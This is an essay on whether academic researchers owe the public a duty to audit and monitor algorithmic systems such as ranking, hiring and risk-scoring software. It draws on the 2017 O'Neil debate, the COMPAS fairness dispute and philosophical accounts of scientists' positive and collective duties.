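# Do researchers have a public obligation to monitor algorithmic systems? Academics as independent observers

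## How algorithmic systems go wrong, and the call for academics to watch them

Software now determines much of what people see and get, including the order of posts and search results, whom an employer interviews, and what an insurer charges. Some scholars argue that academic researchers have a duty to the public to watch for the harm this software does and report what they find, because they are skilled and independent of the companies that run it. Others answer that academics have long done this. Outsiders also may not be able to see enough to do it well.

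Data & Society's primer *Algorithmic Accountability* defines an algorithm as a set of instructions for how a computer should carry out a task. An *algorithmic system* is broader. It includes software that ranks, recommends, scores, decides or generates content, together with the data, people and rules around it. The Council of Europe's human rights guidelines for its member states, *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1* (2020), add that these systems work at scale and in real time. The "For You" timeline on X is an example. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced it through X's published code. When a user opens the timeline, the service gathers about 1,700 posts, predicts how the user will engage with each, removes those too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements.

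An *algorithm audit* is a systematic test of what an algorithmic system does, carried out to hold someone accountable for it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of forensic DNA software, adopts Birhane and colleagues' definition of an audit as an independent assessment against stated expectations, and stresses that a thorough performance test alone is not an audit. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising and the profiling of minors on TikTok, describes the usual procedure for social media, in which researchers choose a question, design user profiles and sequences of actions that imitate real users, and analyse what the platform recommends.

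Most outside researchers work with *black-box access*, which covers a system's inputs and outputs but not its workings. For example, they might type the same query into a search engine from two different accounts and compare the results. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, contrast this with white-box access to a model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to things like documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. In practice, according to Bekavac and Mayer, black-box methods can show what a system does but not why.

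### Three ways a system goes astray

A system may pursue the wrong target. Designers have to give it something it can count, and the countable thing is often only a stand-in for what anyone wants. The political scientist David Lazer gives a simple case in Northeastern University's *Researchers from Northeastern, MIT, Facebook, Google, Microsoft make a case*. Suppose a search engine ranks pages purely by how often people click on them. Somebody sets up a network of computers to click on a page claiming that ground-up peach pits cure cancer. The page rises, more patients find it, and the ranking has done exactly what its designers specified. Real targets are more elaborate but have the same weakness. Bekavac and Mayer relay figures from a documentation file that accompanied X's first code release, in 2023: one reply to a post weighed as much as 27 likes, or as much as 150 if the author of the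 post reacted to it. A weight like that favours posts that start conversations, and presumably also posts that start quarrels. (How much it did in practice is unknown, because the release lacked the underlying models and data.)

A system can also work worse for some groups than for others. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Data & Society's *Toward Accountability* describes a May 2016 report by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that among defendants who never reoffended, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

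Both statements can be true together, as a hypothetical example shows. Take two groups of 1,000 people, and a score under which 60% of those labelled "high risk" and 20% of those labelled "low risk" go on to reoffend in both groups. In group A, 400 people reoffend, so 500 must have been labelled high risk, including 200 who do not reoffend. In group B, 300 people reoffend, so 250 must have been labelled high risk, including 100 who do not reoffend. The score passes Northpointe's test because each label corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups. It fails ProPublica's because it wrongly labels 33% of the people who do not reoffend in group A (200 of 600) but only 14% in group B (100 of 700). An observer who reports that a system is unfair has chosen a standard of fairness, and has to defend that choice as well as the measurement.

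Lastly, a system's behaviour may change after release. According to Bekavac and Mayer, X's 2025 update added 65,319 lines of code and removed 3,195 in a single step, and brought the company's language model, Grok, into moderation, annotation and ranking. Auditors would have had to recheck anything they had established about the 2023 system. Behaviour can also change without anyone rewriting the code, because each use of a system can prompt adjustments in how it works, as the Council of Europe notes. This is the main reason people who write about these systems speak of ongoing monitoring as well as one-off testing.

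### Why the people harmed often cannot tell

Readers of a printed newspaper know that they all see the same advertisements, but readers of the online edition don't know what others see. In *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*, Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues call this loss of shared context "epistemic fragmentation" and argue that it undermines regulation that relies on complaints. Most complaints about advertising have come from third parties who knew enough to recognise a danger to somebody else, such as a financial adviser who reports a fraudulent tax scheme or a teacher who reports an advertisement that plays on teenagers' worries about their bodies. Once a platform targets each person separately, the adviser and the teacher never see those advertisements and so cannot report them.

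Harm by omission is even harder to notice. Suppose a site shows an advertisement for a well-paid job to 30 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women. A woman who isn't shown the advertisement doesn't know it exists. Even if she did, her own case wouldn't be evidence of unequal treatment, because most men weren't shown it either. The fault is the difference between the two rates, which only someone who can compare many people's results can detect.

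*Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* extends the point beyond advertising to individual predictions in healthcare and insurance. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes a related argument about AI assistants, whose harms, such as emotional dependency, can build up over months in steps too small for the user to notice. Because the developer is in a privileged position to see the pattern, the paper gives the developer the obligation to look for it. Milano and colleagues also do not assign monitoring to academics. They doubt that regulators or platforms have the contextual knowledge to monitor well, and they favour a "civic model" in which consumers take an active part. Unseen harm is a reason for somebody to monitor these systems, but showing that universities should do it takes further argument.

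### The call to academics

*The Rise of the Social Algorithm* (Lazer, 2015), a commentary in *Science*, made an early case for academic involvement. It discussed a study by Facebook's own researchers of about 10 million American users with self-declared political views. The researchers found that the news feed filtered what people saw along ideological lines, though modestly compared with the users' own choices of friends and reading. Lazer praised Facebook for publishing the work, but saw a need for scientists to study such systems "in a manner that is independent of the Facebooks of the world". Facebook had sharply cut the data available to outside applications on 30 April 2015. This benefited privacy, but Lazer feared that soon only Facebook's employees would be able to study Facebook.

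Lazer's wording is milder than later retellings might suggest. He described a need, wrote that critics would at times have to speak truth to power, and proposed a new field of research, but he did not write that scientists were failing in a duty. Instead, he said that companies should support research on the ethics of what they build. Lazer was also among the more than two dozen researchers who called for a science of "machine behavior" in *Nature* in 2019. Northeastern University reported that the group included staff of Microsoft, Google and Facebook, so that appeal was more for study than for independence.

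In *The Ivory Tower Can’t Keep Ignoring Tech*, a *New York Times* opinion piece of 14 November 2017, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil wrote that academics had been "asleep at the wheel" (O'Neil, 2017). O'Neil, who had written a popular book on harmful algorithms, argued that lawmakers needed someone unbiased to explain what can go wrong when computers make decisions, and that academics had left this to lobbyists and to colleagues who had gone to work in industry. She said journalists did expose faults, but often only after a disaster, and they missed the small everyday ones. She wanted research on hiring algorithms that seem to filter out people with mental health disorders, flawed statistical assessments of teachers, oppressive scheduling software, and sentencing algorithms that "fail twice as often for black defendants". If that last phrase refers to COMPAS, it is looser than ProPublica's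 finding, which concerned one kind of error. O'Neil looked to academics because they have, at least in theory, much more freedom of inquiry than technologists inside a company, who are in no position to criticise their own work.

She proposed an academic institute for algorithmic accountability with three tasks. It would train future engineers and data scientists in ethics, using real cases. It would run workshops, conferences and clinics where lawyers, policymakers, journalists and others could look for gaps in existing regulation. And it would convene a committee to rethink the ethics of experiments on people in the age of big data. The article also asks for scrutiny of the big technology firms, but none of these tasks is to test systems in use.

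The Council of Europe has since taken up the call in official guidance, but it places the obligation on governments rather than researchers. It recommends that states "initiate, encourage and publish independent research to monitor" the effects of algorithmic systems on society and human rights, and that they protect the researchers, journalists and academics who do it.

### The replies

Academics answered O'Neil within days, and few disputed that the problem was serious. In *The Study of Technology*, a letter to the *New York Times*, the executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge and four associates agreed that the subject was urgent and deserved more attention. But they wrote that scholars had been studying it "for decades" in science and technology studies, the history and philosophy of science, law, applied ethics and computer science. Samir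 Chopra's reply, *Contra Cathy O’Neil, The ‘Ivory Tower’ Does Not ‘Ignore Tech’*, was sharper. He rejected O'Neil's claim that essentially no distinct field took responsibility for understanding and criticising the role of technology. Chopra, who had designed a computer ethics course at Brooklyn College, wrote that science and technology studies was such a field, and also pointed to legal scholars such as Frank Pasquale and Danielle Citron.

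Computer scientists also pointed to work already under way. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of the University of Utah and several co-authors replied with an essay titled "Awake on the Autobahn", which named academic communities already working on the problem. According to a Boise State University summary, he also said that academics were working with industry, governments and journalists, and that an alarmist tone could breed defeatism. Mynatt, Zorn and colleagues (2017), in *CCC Responds to New York Times Article*, replied for the Computing Community Consortium, a body that promotes computing research in the United States. They accepted the problem O'Neil described and strengthened her case by arguing that if Volkswagen could rig ordinary software to cheat on emissions tests, a company could hide bias in an opaque AI system. Their main example of academic success was differential privacy, a mathematical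 theory that measures and limits what an analysis of grouped data can reveal about any one person. Differential privacy is a real achievement, but it is a tool for building better systems and doesn't show whether a particular lender's software is treating applicants badly.

O'Neil later regretted not mentioning the people in the field, and explained that she had mainly been criticizing university administrations that sideline such research.

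### Were academics absent, and must they be present?

The exchange mixed a factual question with a moral one. The factual answer depends largely on what counts as being present. If critical study of technology counts, O'Neil was wrong, as the replies show. Work closer to computer science had also begun. In *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences*, a talk at a 2014 workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, the speaker observed that these issues might be new to computer scientists but were not new to social scientists. *Accountable Algorithms* set out a research agenda in 2015. Several such workshops then grew into a conference, which first met in New York in February 2018, three months after the article (Benthall, 2018, *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018*).

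Researchers have published much less work that tests systems in use. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms. Before 2017, fewer than five were published a year. The figure passed 20 a year from 2021 and 30 in both 2023 and 2024. The review covers only systems that the public can use directly, which excludes sentencing software, for example, and it searched only in English. Even so, O'Neil seems to have been roughly right about the platforms in 2017. A similar article today would have to make a different complaint, that academics do audit platforms but study some platforms and languages far more than others. Of the 176 audits, 67 covered Google Search and five covered TikTok, while 132 focused on English and none on Hindi, which has some 600 million speakers.

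Researchers now complain more about obstruction than neglect. *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2026) found that 72% of the independent AI researchers surveyed named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier. The respondents were members of a group that campaigns on the issue, which may push the figure up. But *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports that a British expert taskforce reached a similar conclusion after a year of gathering evidence: researchers still face significant barriers to accessing social media data.

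None of this settles the moral question. Academics could have been absent in 2017 without wronging anyone, if watching algorithmic systems was never their job. And they could be busy at it now purely out of interest, free to stop tomorrow. The replies to O'Neil defended the profession's record and mostly left open whether the profession owed the public that record in the first place. To get to an obligation one needs a moral principle, for instance that people who can expose serious harm at acceptable cost, when nobody else will, ought to do so. One also needs the facts to fit it. Neither Lazer nor O'Neil set the argument out in full, but put together from what they and their allies wrote, it has five premises:

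1. Algorithmic systems do serious harm that the people harmed, and the public at large, do not see.
2. Academic researchers can detect this harm.
3. Academic researchers are independent observers: they do not rely on a system's operator for money, permission or approval of their results.
4. They can do the work at an acceptable cost to themselves, to the users they study and to their other research.
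5. Nobody else does it well enough.

O'Neil's own article gives reasons to doubt three of these premises. She conceded that academics mostly lack the private data that technology companies hold, which counts against the second premise. Against the third, she wrote that companies quickly hire away academics whose technical skills come close to their own, and that expressing scepticism about technology can create a professional conflict of interest for professors in computer science or law. She also doubted that any department would give up a permanent post for this work, so the fourth seems to require a large sacrifice from whoever acts first.

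## Why researchers might owe the public this work

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a computer scientist who studies databases at a public university has the skills to test it. She had no part in building it and has no particular reason to suspect a problem with it. If she spends the coming year on databases instead, it is not obvious that she has wronged anyone.

Arguments that she ought to test it start from what she is able to do, what the public has paid for, how little the applicants can do for themselves, or what everybody owes to everybody else. Some imply a *role duty*, which comes with her profession or position, while others apply to anyone with the same skills. In every case the duty has to be positive, meaning a duty to do something. Scientific American's *Scientists’ powers and ways they shouldn’t use them* contrasts positive duties with negative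 ones, which few people dispute, such as the duty not to do research that puts people at unjustified risk.

The duty also has to be fairly specific. In *Socially Responsible Science*, De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2023) reviewed what philosophers have written about scientists' responsibilities and concluded that broad appeals give little guidance, since researchers can describe almost any project as benefiting somebody. They think a useful account states who owes what to whom, and whether people who fail deserve blame or have only fallen short of an ideal.

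### Special ability

In June 1945 the refugee physicist James Franck and colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory urged the American government not to launch a surprise atomic attack on a civilian target. In *The Franck Report* (1945), formally the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems*, they claimed no authority on national or international policy, but said events had made them a small group of citizens "cognizant of a grave danger" that the rest of mankind did not know about. They wrote that their acquaintance with the science "imposes on us the obligation" to offer advice. The philosopher Don Howard treats the report as a model for scientists in general. He points out that we expect an off-duty emergency medical technician to help a heart attack victim because few other people know how.

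The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette made a broader argument in her 1994 book *Ethics of Scientific Research*. Janet Stemwedel, a philosopher who first trained as a chemist, summarises it in Scientific American's *What scientists ought to do for non-scientists, and why*. Set out as premises, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The public has pressing needs that only new knowledge can meet.
2. Scientists can produce that knowledge, and hardly anyone else can.
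3. People who alone can meet a pressing need ought to do so.
4. So scientists ought to do the research.

While Franck and his colleagues claimed a duty to speak about what they knew, Shrader-Frechette claims a duty to find things out. She observes that leaving certain research undone can itself put the public at risk. Her version therefore best suits monitoring, which looks for harms that nobody has found yet.

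It is hard to know where such a duty stops. In 2010 Scott Kern, a cancer researcher, published an essay asking whether colleagues at Johns Hopkins who stayed out of the laboratory on a Sunday afternoon had lost sight of what they owed to patients. Stemwedel criticizes the essay in Scientific American's *Are you saying I can’t go home until we cure cancer?*. If ability and need are enough to create a duty, she asks, why does it fall only on people who have already trained? Everyone who might get cancer could have studied biology. The database researcher faces a similar problem, because she could probably also help hospitals spot infections or election officials secure their voter rolls, and she doesn't have time for all of it.

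Stemwedel answers that offering help differs from doing everything one possibly can. A healthy person may donate a kidney, but nobody can demand both kidneys along with the heart and lungs. She concludes that scientists as a group probably should help with the problems they are equipped to solve, and that a society that asks this of them owes them resources and a reasonable life in return. Scientists then have an *imperfect duty*, which requires them to pursue an end but leaves open when, how and how much. This seems a good reply, but an imperfect duty to be useful doesn't require the database researcher to test hiring software.

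This may also not be a duty of academics in particular. Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, imagines being the only person close enough to save a drowning child. That person must save the child, but the duty is a general one that they happen to be best placed to meet, and nobody holds the role of "closest-to-the-child". Likewise, the argument from ability applies to the database researcher, even though she has never touched the system, but it applies equally to a programmer at a bank who knows how to run the same test. The argument also depends on the second premise, and the near-monopoly that Franck's group had on its subject in 1945 has no real counterpart here. ProPublica's reporters, for example, analysed COMPAS without holding university posts.

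### An implicit contract

Public money supports nearly every scientist who trains to doctoral level in the United States. Weil (2002), in *Making Sense of Scientists’ Responsibilities at the Interface of Science and Society*, reports that Shrader-Frechette describes an "implicit contract" between scientists and society. Society gives scientists education, status and funding, and lets them choose most of their own problems, expecting the public to benefit. Scientists who accept these advantages on those terms owe the public that benefit.

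In *What Is the Social Responsibility of Climate Scientists?*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes (2020) reaches a similar view by comparing professions. Doctors and lawyers have clients, and codes of conduct that set out what they owe those clients, while scientists mostly have neither. But she argues that when taxpayers fund the research, the American people are the clients, and that scientists who justify their work by its value to humanity have all of humanity as clients.

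Some official documents state part of this bargain, but weakly. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013) notes that the 2009 edition of *On Being a Scientist*, the US National Academies' ethics booklet for researchers, lists a duty "to act in ways that serve the public" among a scientist's three main obligations. The same edition gives social responsibility less emphasis than the previous one. Also in 2009, according to Titus's *Thoughts on Social Responsibility and RCR*, the National Institutes of Health directed universities with its training grants to consider teaching material on "the scientist as a responsible member of society", which did not oblige them to teach it.

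An obvious objection to the idea of a contract between researchers and the public is that nobody signed one. In Scientific American's *What do I owe society for my scientific training?*, Stemwedel uses herself as the test case. She took a chemistry doctorate between 1989 and 1993 without paying tuition, on a stipend of $1,000 a month. She and her fellow students didn't seem to know that public money made this possible, and nobody judged their research by its usefulness to society. She published four papers and then left chemistry for good. She can't say whether she has repaid the public, because nobody ever set the amount she owed. Weil adds that critics might accept the contract but argue that it requires nothing extra, since scientists already serve society by pursuing knowledge.

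Stemwedel herself gives part of a reply in Scientific American's *What do we owe you, and who's "we" anyway?*. Many obligations, such as a parent's, come from relationships rather than documents. Weil also relays the view of a young scientist, Melanie Leitner, that researchers should not expect the public to go on paying unless they try to keep the arrangement mutually beneficial. So scientists probably do owe the public something, but it is harder to say what would meet that obligation. If the database researcher's methods let hospitals search patient records faster, she has given the public something for its money, and it would be odd to say she had failed in her obligation because she didn't audit anyone.

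Besides money, the public gives academics unusual freedom to choose their subjects and publish unwelcome results, which is why O'Neil turned to them. If that freedom exists partly so that somebody can criticise powerful organisations without fear for their job, a profession that never used it that way would be wasting some of what the public gave it. This argument applies to the profession as a whole and doesn't show that every professor has to do such work.

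Unlike ability, the contract distinguishes the academic from the programmer at the bank. But it limits the duty in awkward ways. Industry paid for 65% of American research and development in 2013, according to a figure cited by de Melo-Martín and Intemann, and a privately funded researcher would owe the public correspondingly less. And if the hiring software also ranks applicants in Brazil, a duty based on taxes does not extend to them, because they have paid nothing towards an American professor's salary. It would include them only if one goes further, as Oreskes does, and counts all of humanity as the client.

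### The people who depend on the system

A third argument starts from the applicants. They depend on the score, usually cannot refuse it, and cannot compare their results with other people's. This gives them a strong claim to protection. If those who should protect them don't, the duty falls to others who can, including the database researcher.

Several of the writers above rely on something like this. Shrader-Frechette lists the rights of people affected by research among the sources of scientists' duties. Oreskes describes a "sentinel" responsibility, in effect a duty to warn, and limits it to threats that ordinary people have no other way of knowing about.

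But a person's need for protection does not settle who must provide it. The company controls the software, the employer chose to buy it, and a regulator may have the legal job of checking it, so the duty falls on each of them before it falls on a stranger at a university. The literature usually bases researchers' duties on some tie between researcher and victim. De Melo-Martín and Intemann report, for example, that some theorists give climate researchers special responsibilities to Indigenous peoples because of the history of colonisation, and that others give researchers duties to people affected by their field. The database researcher has neither kind of tie to the applicants.

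A defender can answer that a bystander must call an ambulance even when the driver who caused the crash has fled. That is right, but the bystander's duty is lighter than the driver's and exists only if the driver has gone. The argument therefore applies to the database researcher only if companies, employers and regulators are failing at the job.

Where the condition holds, this argument, unlike the others, helps determine what to study first. A researcher who reasons from dependence would start with systems that people can neither avoid nor inspect, and with people whom nobody else is checking on. By that standard, academics have chosen badly so far, since their platform audits have mostly covered English and neglected languages such as Hindi.

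Researchers also need some caution when they claim to act for other people. Oreskes describes physical oceanographers who set out in the 1990s to measure ocean warming and insisted that society needed the answer. They had not thought about how the project might affect marine life or about the law that protects it. Environmental, community and animal protection groups sued and stopped the project.

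### What everyone owes

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas begins with the duty all adults have not to be reckless or negligent. Her argument doesn't rely on special powers or contracts. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she defines recklessness as knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence as creating such a risk unknowingly when the person should have known about it. Someone who burns brush off a field in a dry summer is negligent if they never consider that the fire might spread, and reckless if they consider it and light the fire anyway.

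A profession can occasionally excuse its members from a general duty. A defence lawyer who learns of a client's past crimes need not report them, but only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Douglas finds no comparable arrangement for science. Nobody else is in place to think through the consequences of each experiment, and anyone who took over the task would have to follow the research at every stage with the power to change it, which would end scientists' autonomy. So scientists must either consider the consequences themselves or give up the autonomy they value.

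Her best example is the first test of a plutonium bomb. Somebody had suggested that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hans Bethe, a physicist on the project, investigated and showed that it could not happen. Hardly anyone outside the project could have thought of the question, let alone answered it.

This is a persuasive account of what scientists owe for their own work, and it requires very little philosophy. But it is nearly useless for the database researcher, because recklessness and negligence are faults in people who create risks, and she has created none. Douglas says that the power of science makes the responsibility more urgent but does not create it. In her view, it is the same duty that drivers have to take care on the road. It applies to the people who design ranking methods, including academics, and to a professor who advises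 the company. It does not require outside researchers to inspect those systems, just as it does not require drivers to inspect other people's brakes.

Besides taking care, ordinary morality requires people to report wrongdoing they had no part in. Douglas's own example relies on this duty. The lawyer may stay silent about the client's crimes, she writes, "whereas the rest of us would have a moral obligation to report such activity". Likewise, if the database researcher applies for a job and stumbles on evidence that the software rejects everyone over fifty, she ought to tell somebody who can act on it. Anyone would have this duty, not only publicly paid academics. But it begins only when she learns of the problem, and it doesn't require her to look for one.

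### The case for leaving scientists free

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, thought talk of social responsibility threatened science. He wrote in 1947 that understanding nature takes everything we have, and that in attempting it "man can dare to accept no handicaps". Douglas takes him to mean that knowledge is so valuable that society must release scientists from other responsibilities to get it. She replies that nobody really values knowledge that highly. We would not hand over our children for chemical testing, even if controlled tests on humans were the only way to learn the chemicals' full effects.

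Jalloh finds a better argument in Bridgman's lectures, essays and letters. If scientists have a moral obligation to make sure that society uses their discoveries well, then society has a right to demand this of them and to punish those who refuse. Bridgman denied that society has any such right over a person's labour. He was wary of the Marxist slogan "From each according to his ability", and he thought a free society had to be tolerant enough not to make such demands. Politicians and policymakers could already control dangerous discoveries by choosing which research to fund and which industries to regulate. Scientists were welcome to choose to help as citizens, and Bridgman did. He measured how uranium and plutonium behave under high pressure for the Manhattan Project, and in 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto, which urged peace in response to the hydrogen bomb.

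This objection is more serious for a duty to monitor than for anything in Douglas's paper. Douglas asks scientists to take care over work they have chosen, but a duty to monitor would oblige them to take on work they didn't choose, on the grounds that they are able to do it. That is very close to what Bridgman feared, and Douglas's point about children and chemicals doesn't answer it.

Two considerations weaken this argument. First, a duty can exist even if no one has the right to enforce it. We can think less of a person who never helps anybody and still not want the state to step in. De Melo-Martín and Intemann allow for such obligations, where failure invites criticism but no sanction. Second, Bridgman himself allowed an exception. In his last book, which Jalloh quotes, he favoured compulsory service for everyone in wartime, with each person ideally finding the niche where they could contribute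 most. He evidently accepted that a common danger can justify requiring people to contribute according to their ability. The disagreement is then about how grave the danger must be, and few people would consider hiring software as grave a danger as a world war.

Bridgman's position reflects an older and more widely held view, the *value-free ideal*, which holds that scientists should judge theories and experiments without regard to the moral, political or social consequences of their verdict. Jalloh defends a version of it by comparing science to chess. A player may be right to make a weak move to teach an opponent something, but it is still a bad chess move. Similarly, a scientist may serve justice or make money, but those aims cannot count as reasons for accepting a scientific result.

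A duty to monitor is compatible with most of this. The duty affects which question a researcher chooses, while the ideal governs how she weighs the evidence. An auditor who wants to protect applicants must still report that the software treats them fairly if the data show that. Some conflict remains because the auditor must first choose a standard of fairness, as with COMPAS. De Melo-Martín and Intemann discuss a partial remedy, in which scientists state such value judgements openly so that others can see how a different choice would have changed the result.

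J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, made a more practical complaint in *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948). He thought that scientists taking responsibility for the fruits of their work had never achieved much and never would, though he did not argue against it. At worst, he thought, it became an excuse for them to meddle in fields they knew nothing about. He wrote that no scientist can predict what a piece of research will do for other people, except that sound work will produce knowledge. In his view, a scientist's true responsibility is "to the integrity and vigor of his science", together with a duty, collective if not individual, to communicate the truths found.

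His point about prediction has much less force against audits than against nuclear physics. Nobody in the 1920s could predict where the study of the atom would lead, but a person who tests hiring software knows well what the result is for. A duty to communicate findings is also half of what the advocates of monitoring want. The warning about meddling does apply, because being able to show that a ranking is skewed doesn't make someone an authority on employment law. Oreskes similarly thinks scientists should speak up within their "proximate expertise" and hand over to other experts on what to do about the problem.

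The remaining worry is credibility, and the best-known case is Sherwood Rowland, one of the chemists who predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, could destroy the ozone layer. He then publicly insisted that governments control them. The chemical industry attacked him, and so did some of his colleagues, who argued for keeping him off scientific assessments of ozone because his activism made the process look biased. Oreskes notes that the assessment panels sometimes included scientists from industry. Rowland asked what use it was to have a science good enough to make predictions if scientists were going to "stand around and wait for them to come true".

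Oreskes thinks that researchers misjudge this risk. When she and her co-workers asked scientists about speaking in public, many said they would lose credibility, but they feared losing it with other scientists. As a warning, they usually cited James Hansen, the NASA climate modeller who testified to Congress in 1988. Oreskes knows of no evidence that the general public thinks less of him for testifying, and points to his many prizes. The interviews are good evidence of what scientists fear. The argument about Hansen is weaker, because prizes don't show what the public thinks, and some people may have stopped listening to him even if many others admire him.

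The risk to credibility is probably greater for someone who monitors companies than it was for Rowland, because the value of an outside check depends on people believing that the checker has no stake in the result. *The Ethical Challenges of Socially Responsible Science* (Resnik and Elliott, 2016) treats this as a standing difficulty, not as a reason to withdraw. It describes dilemmas in choosing problems, publishing and sharing data, and dealing with society, in all of which scientists have to weigh social responsibilities against their other professional commitments and avoid compromising their objectivity. Researchers therefore have to take the possible loss of credibility into account, but it would cancel the duty only if speaking up lost them so much trust that their warnings stopped working.

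### From warning to watching

In most of the cases in this debate, unlike the database researcher's, the scientists either contributed to the danger or already knew about it.

| | Danger already established | Danger only possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientist's own project** | Franck's group warns about the bomb it is helping to build | Bethe checks whether the test could ignite the atmosphere |
| **Someone else's product** | Rowland warns about chemicals that industry makes | The database researcher tests the hiring software |

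Rowland comes closest. Other people made the chlorofluorocarbons, and nobody knew of the danger until he and his colleagues worked it out. But Oreskes bases his duty on what he learned from the research. She illustrates this duty by imagining that the chemists had published only in scientific journals and that no politician ever heard of the problem. Fifty years later, skin cancer and cataracts are soaring, harvests are shrinking, and it is too late to repair the damage. The chemists in that story have plainly let people down. If no chemist had ever looked into the matter, the result would have been just as bad, but no one would have kept quiet about anything. Oreskes gives no reason why chemists would have had to study those compounds rather than others.

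Finding a harmful system also takes far more work than reporting one. Suppose, for illustration, that one hiring system in twenty does serious hidden harm and that testing a system takes six months. Someone who already knows which system is harmful can write to the regulator in an afternoon. Someone who has to find one should expect to test about twenty, which would take ten years, and nearly all of those tests will turn up nothing serious. Clean results have some value to applicants and honest vendors, but they seldom do much for a researcher's career. A principle that requires people to help when the burden is modest easily covers writing the letter, but it is much less clear that it covers ten years of testing.

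Feinberg helps narrow the gap by counting "willful blindness" to the size of a risk as a form of negligence. It would be strange if scientists could escape a duty to warn by making sure they never found anything out. So once the database researcher has some reason to be suspicious, perhaps because several former students report the same odd rejection, she can't just ignore it. Without such a reason, though, she is no more willfully blind to this software than to thousands of other products.

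If the first premise of the case for monitoring is true, she does know in general that systems of this sort harm people who cannot tell they are being harmed. Jalloh's example of the drowning child can be adapted to this situation. A passer-by must pull a drowning child out of the lake, but need not walk the shore every day in case one falls in. If children drown there every summer and nobody keeps watch, however, the town has done wrong by not arranging for a lifeguard. Residents who swim well then have some reason to help set up a rota and perhaps to take a shift, though none of them is at fault for being elsewhere on a given day unless it was their shift.

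The best argument for a duty to look for harm needs more than one of the four grounds. The applicants depend on the software and need someone to examine it, which the researcher has the skill to do. Public funding and academic freedom are reasons to turn to her before the programmer at the bank. Together, these grounds support a duty for researchers to spend part of their careers on problems like this one, or to back colleagues who do, provided that outsiders can detect the harm without too great a burden and that nobody else already does the job. They don't require anyone to study this particular software or to do so this year. With so much discretion, every able researcher can leave the work to the others. This strengthens the argument in *Ten simple rules for socially responsible science* (2023) for relying on scientific organisations instead of adding to the load of individual scientists.

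## What the duty would ask, and of whom

Monitoring combines two tasks, looking for harm and reporting harm already found, and a duty to report is much easier to defend. Suppose a statistician applying for a job happens to notice that the hiring software rejects everyone over fifty. Now suppose a database researcher could test the same software but studies something else, and nobody else in their discipline tests hiring software either. The database researcher would have to look for the harm before being able to report it.

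The statistician has a *perfect duty*, philosophers' term for a duty to do one particular thing. *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), a University of Toronto dissertation, contrasts the perfect duty to rescue a child drowning in front of us with the imperfect duty to help needy people far away. Someone who pulls the child out has done everything the duty required. Nobody ever finishes helping the needy, but people can do their share. The dissertation doesn't treat either duty as necessarily more pressing.

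By this standard, the statistician must tell somebody who can stop the rejections. He may be the only person with the evidence, and once he has passed it on, he can go back to his own work. The database researcher's duty is at most imperfect.

The boundary between these duties is not sharp. *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness* (2015) argues that the latitude in an imperfect duty "shrinks away" in certain circumstances, so that a duty to rescue is a duty to help that leaves no choice. Similarly, the database researcher can't just ignore complaints from former students, as noted earlier, and her freedom to work on something else shrinks as they add up.

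Reporting also involves some investigation. Before he accuses anyone, the statistician ought to check his suspicion, perhaps by comparing his experience with that of other applicants of various ages. But he has a specific question about one system, and answering it doesn't oblige him to inspect any others.

A discipline in which no one monitors algorithmic systems is harder to judge. It resembles a town without a lifeguard, but it has no equivalent of the town council, which can hire one.

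### Can a discipline have a duty?

*Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013) argues that only moral agents can have duties to act, and that a group counts as an agent only if it has enough structure. The philosopher Stephanie Collins develops this view in her book *Group Duties*. Gendreau (2020) explains in a review that Collins sorts groups into combinations, coalitions and collectives. A collective has shared goals and a shared way of making decisions. Computer science has no shared way to decide to test hiring software, so on this view it makes no sense to blame the discipline for failing to do so. A university, a funding agency or a professional society can make decisions, so each can have a duty and neglect it.

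The 2013 article holds that when only an organised group could do something valuable, and no such group exists, individuals may still have "collectivisation duties" to take steps towards forming one. For the database researcher, this could mean proposing a shared testing programme to her department, or voting for someone else's proposal.

*Getting Our Act Together*, a book on collective moral obligations, argues instead that people can hold an obligation jointly without forming a group agent, if they have reason to think a joint effort would work best and can settle on individual contributions that fit together. The two accounts differ on whether an unorganised discipline can itself have an obligation, but they would require much the same of its members.

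Sharing the work greatly reduces the burden on each person. In the earlier illustration, one person needed ten years to test twenty hiring systems. Twenty researchers could each test one in six months, which is less than 2% of a thirty-year career and seems a modest sacrifice. Someone would have to keep a list of who was testing what, though, because without coordination the researchers might well all test the same three famous products, much as platform auditors have concentrated on Google Search.

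*Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that a member of a group is excused from her part of a shared duty only if she reasonably doubts that the others will do theirs and is ready to act in case they do. On this account, it isn't enough for one of the twenty to say that the plan depends on the other nineteen, who show no sign of starting. If she would refuse to help even if they began, she fails the second condition. And if all twenty are ready and tell each other so, they no longer have a reason for doubt.

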